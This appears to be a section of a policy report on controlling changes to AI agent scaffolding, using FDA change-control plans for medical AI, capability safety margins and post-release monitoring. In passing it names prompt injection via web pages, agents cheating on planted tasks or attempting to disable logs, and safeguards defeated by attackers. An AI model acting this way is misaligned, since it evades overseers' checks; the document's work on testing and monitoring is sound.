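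### Change plans for medical AI

FDA has a similar scheme for medical devices that use AI. A law passed in December 2022 lets a manufacturer make a significant change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan that FDA has already authorised. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that each plan have three parts. The December 2024 version defines them in detail.

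| Part of the plan | For a medical device | For scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes, and how the changed device should perform | Each permitted change and its limits |
| Modification protocol | How the company will develop, test and introduce the changes, with pass marks set in advance | The tests, margins and scoring rules, and how to reverse a change |
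| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the plan, and how the company will reduce the risks | What each change could make worse, alone or together with the others |

A plan can also cover updates that software makes automatically. An AI developer could use such a plan for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, if every rewrite had to pass the tests before the agent used it.

Some manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the law requires them to compare theirs with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, to guard against gradual decline.

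One authorised plan covers Fibresolve, software that checks chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA (2025) cleared the plan on 7 November 2025. It lets the manufacturer, Imvaria, change the model's architecture, add training data and give the model extra patient information alongside the scan. Each new version must perform no worse than the old one, within a margin. If Imvaria departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new clearance.

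Imvaria has since used the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When this information is missing, the software uses the old model. The researchers, several of whom work for Imvaria, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, with a margin of 10 percentage points set in advance.

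| | Old version | New version | Change, in pp | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Other patients whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 | −0.5 to +3.7 |

The update passed easily, but the margin was generous. If detection fell 10 points from 41%, the software would miss almost a quarter of the patients it used to find.

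The comparison also shared a weakness with the original evidence. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* notes that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment, so FDA required a further study after release. Because the update was tested on the same patients, a pass cannot remove FDA's doubt about newer scans. A scaffolding retest has the same limitation. If the original tasks were unrealistic, the developer may learn little about real use when a new configuration matches the old score.

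Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers who counted them could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Perhaps many do not know far enough ahead what they will want to change.

### A plan for scaffolding

A developer of a general assistant might write a plan like the one below. The limits are illustrative, and every comparison is with the configuration that had the last full evaluation.

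| Permitted change | Tests before release | Pass mark | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the token budget from 10 million to at most 100 million | Hacking tasks; rule-following after compaction | Hacking score below a fixed limit; rule violations up by less than 2 pp | Any larger budget |
| Update the browser without adding functions | Hidden instructions in web pages; risky requests that invite a search | Attack success below a fixed limit; safe answers down by less than 2 pp | A browser that can log in or make payments |
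| Use up to eight sub-agents with the existing tools | Tasks with a planted cheat; harmful requests split into pieces | Cheating and harmful compliance each up by less than 2 pp | Memory that sub-agents share between customers |
| Reword tool descriptions in-house | Multi-step tasks; choices between a safer and a riskier tool | Risky choices up by less than 2 pp | Descriptions from outside suppliers |

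The last column matters as much as the others because people tend to stretch a permission that has no stated limit. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the EU's exemption for planned changes to high-risk systems does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider could try to cover almost anything with a phrase like "improvements to tools".

The plan also needs a rule for combinations of changes. If the developer raises the budget and adds sub-agents in the same month, it should test them together, even if each has already passed when tested alone.

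One objection to all such plans is that they cannot cover tools that do not exist yet. A developer that tested every combination of its tools in 2025 learned nothing about a tool invented in 2026. The new tool falls outside the plan, so adding it requires new evidence, just as leaving a design space counts as a change. The plan still saves work on foreseeable changes, which leaves more time for testing unfamiliar ones.

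This reply depends on someone noticing that a tool is new. A supplier may add payments to a browser tool in a routine update without renaming it, so the developer has to compare what the tool can do before and after the update. Noticing new tools is harder when an agent can run code and reach the internet, because it can download or write them during a task. A list of permitted tools limits such an agent only if the sandbox enforces it.

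### Keeping a safety margin for capability

A developer claiming that a model cannot do something dangerous can also plan for changes it cannot list. The developer elicits the model's strongest performance it can and requires the result to stay well below the danger threshold. This margin leaves room for later improvements by the developer or anyone else.

The size of the gap should depend on how much scaffolding is likely to improve while people still use the model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolding and other enhancements that developers add after a model's initial training, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Matching most of the enhancements would have taken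 more than 5 times as much compute, and matching some would have taken more than 20 times as much. The figures come from much weaker models than today's, and developers now build many of the same techniques into their products from the start.

The study also measured how large each gain was, but a developer setting a margin needs to know how fast gains arrive. The newer scaffolding experiments do not provide a rate either, because they mostly compare set-ups that were available at the same time. METR tracks capability over the years, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR chooses a suitable scaffolding for each model, so growth from one model to the next combines better training with better scaffolding.

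A developer can estimate its own rate by retesting the same model every six months with the best scaffolding then available. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, would be a convenient score because it isn't capped at 100%.

Suppose a developer's previous model had a time horizon of 90 minutes, and better scaffolding raised this to 120 minutes in six months. That is growth of about 5% a month. On 1 January 2027 the developer measures its new model at 3 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 5 hours. It has decided that a horizon of 8 hours would be dangerous. If *S* is the starting value, *T* the threshold and *g* the monthly growth rate, the margin lasts

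*t* = ln(*T* ÷ *S*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) months

| Starting value | 5% growth a month | 10% growth a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (best estimate) | 20.1 months, to September 2028 | 10.3 months, to November 2027 |
| 5 hours (upper limit) | 9.6 months, to October 2027 | 4.9 months, to May 2027 |

The developer should treat the claim as expiring in October 2027 rather than September 2028, because the model may already be more capable than the best estimate. The faster growth rate is a good reason to measure again before May, and the developer should start early because METR says one of its evaluations usually takes at least one to two weeks. For the margin to last a full year at 5% monthly growth, the upper limit would have to be below 8 ÷ 1.05¹², or about 4.5 hours, and this model does not meet that condition.

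The calculation assumes steady growth, but scaffolding can improve in jumps. A single new technique that increased the horizon by 60% would take a model from 5 hours to 8 and use up the whole margin. A new measurement is therefore due by the expiry date at the latest, and sooner if a major improvement is reported.

The starting value may also be too low. If the score was still rising with the token budget when testing stopped, the developer cannot tell how much margin it has. OpenAI says that capability often depends on resources and has no single fixed value, so the developer should state the token budget that its threshold assumes. METR's tasks mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a margin in time horizon is poor evidence about other risks, such as biological weapons. METR also warned in May 2026 that its task set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours,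 so developers of the most capable models may need harder tasks before they can claim any margin.

### Scaffolding that other people build

Customers combine models with their own prompts, tools and memory, and attackers build scaffolding to cause harm. Neither group asks the developer to approve its changes, so a change plan does not bind them. A capability margin can cover both groups' changes if the developer's testers worked about as hard as a capable outsider would and the assumed growth rate was high enough.

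A margin is much less useful for safeguards. Their resistance to attack may not decline steadily, because a single discovery can defeat a safeguard completely, as UK AISI's testers showed with GPT-5.5. The developer still has to test against the strongest attacker it expects to face, but with a limited budget, because OpenAI warns that an excessive one can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

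Tendencies have no such margin either, because they have no maximum to measure. The developer can test a sample of typical customer set-ups but has to rely on monitoring for the rest.

### Monitoring after release

When a developer runs the model on its own servers, each request normally contains the customer's instructions and tool descriptions, so the developer can count how many customers now use setups outside the range it tested. If a tenth of customers now give the model a payment tool that no evaluation included, that is a reason to run new tests before anything goes wrong. Privacy commitments may limit what the developer can read, and it cannot see what a customer's software does between requests.

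Monitoring must also detect slow changes. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of performance, because that is not a reportable event. A developer that waits for incident reports would also miss gradual changes. Developers should regularly check a random sample of sessions and compare the rate of unsafe actions with the rate at release.

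The more sessions a developer checks, the smaller the increase in unsafe actions it can detect. Suppose it checks 1,000 sessions a week. If unsafe actions double from 1% to 2% of sessions, the expected weekly count rises from 10 to 20, which stands out from ordinary variation of about 3 either way. If they double from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected count rises only from 1 to 2, and the developer needs about ten weeks of data to see the change as clearly. For rare and severe failures, searching all sessions for warning signs, such as attempts to disable a log, is better than relying on a random sample.

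The developer also has to watch for better scaffolding outside its own service. When somebody publishes a set-up that seems much stronger, the developer should rerun its capability tests with that set-up and recalculate the margin. Depending on the result, the EU Code may also require it to update its risk report. It should decide in advance what it will do if the margin is gone, such as reducing the token budget or withdrawing a tool until new safeguards are ready.

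None of these remedies works once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer limit people's budgets or withdraw the model. In the example above, it could find in October 2027 that the margin was gone and be unable to respond. A developer that plans to publish the weights therefore needs to establish, before release, a margin that will last as long as people are likely to use the model.
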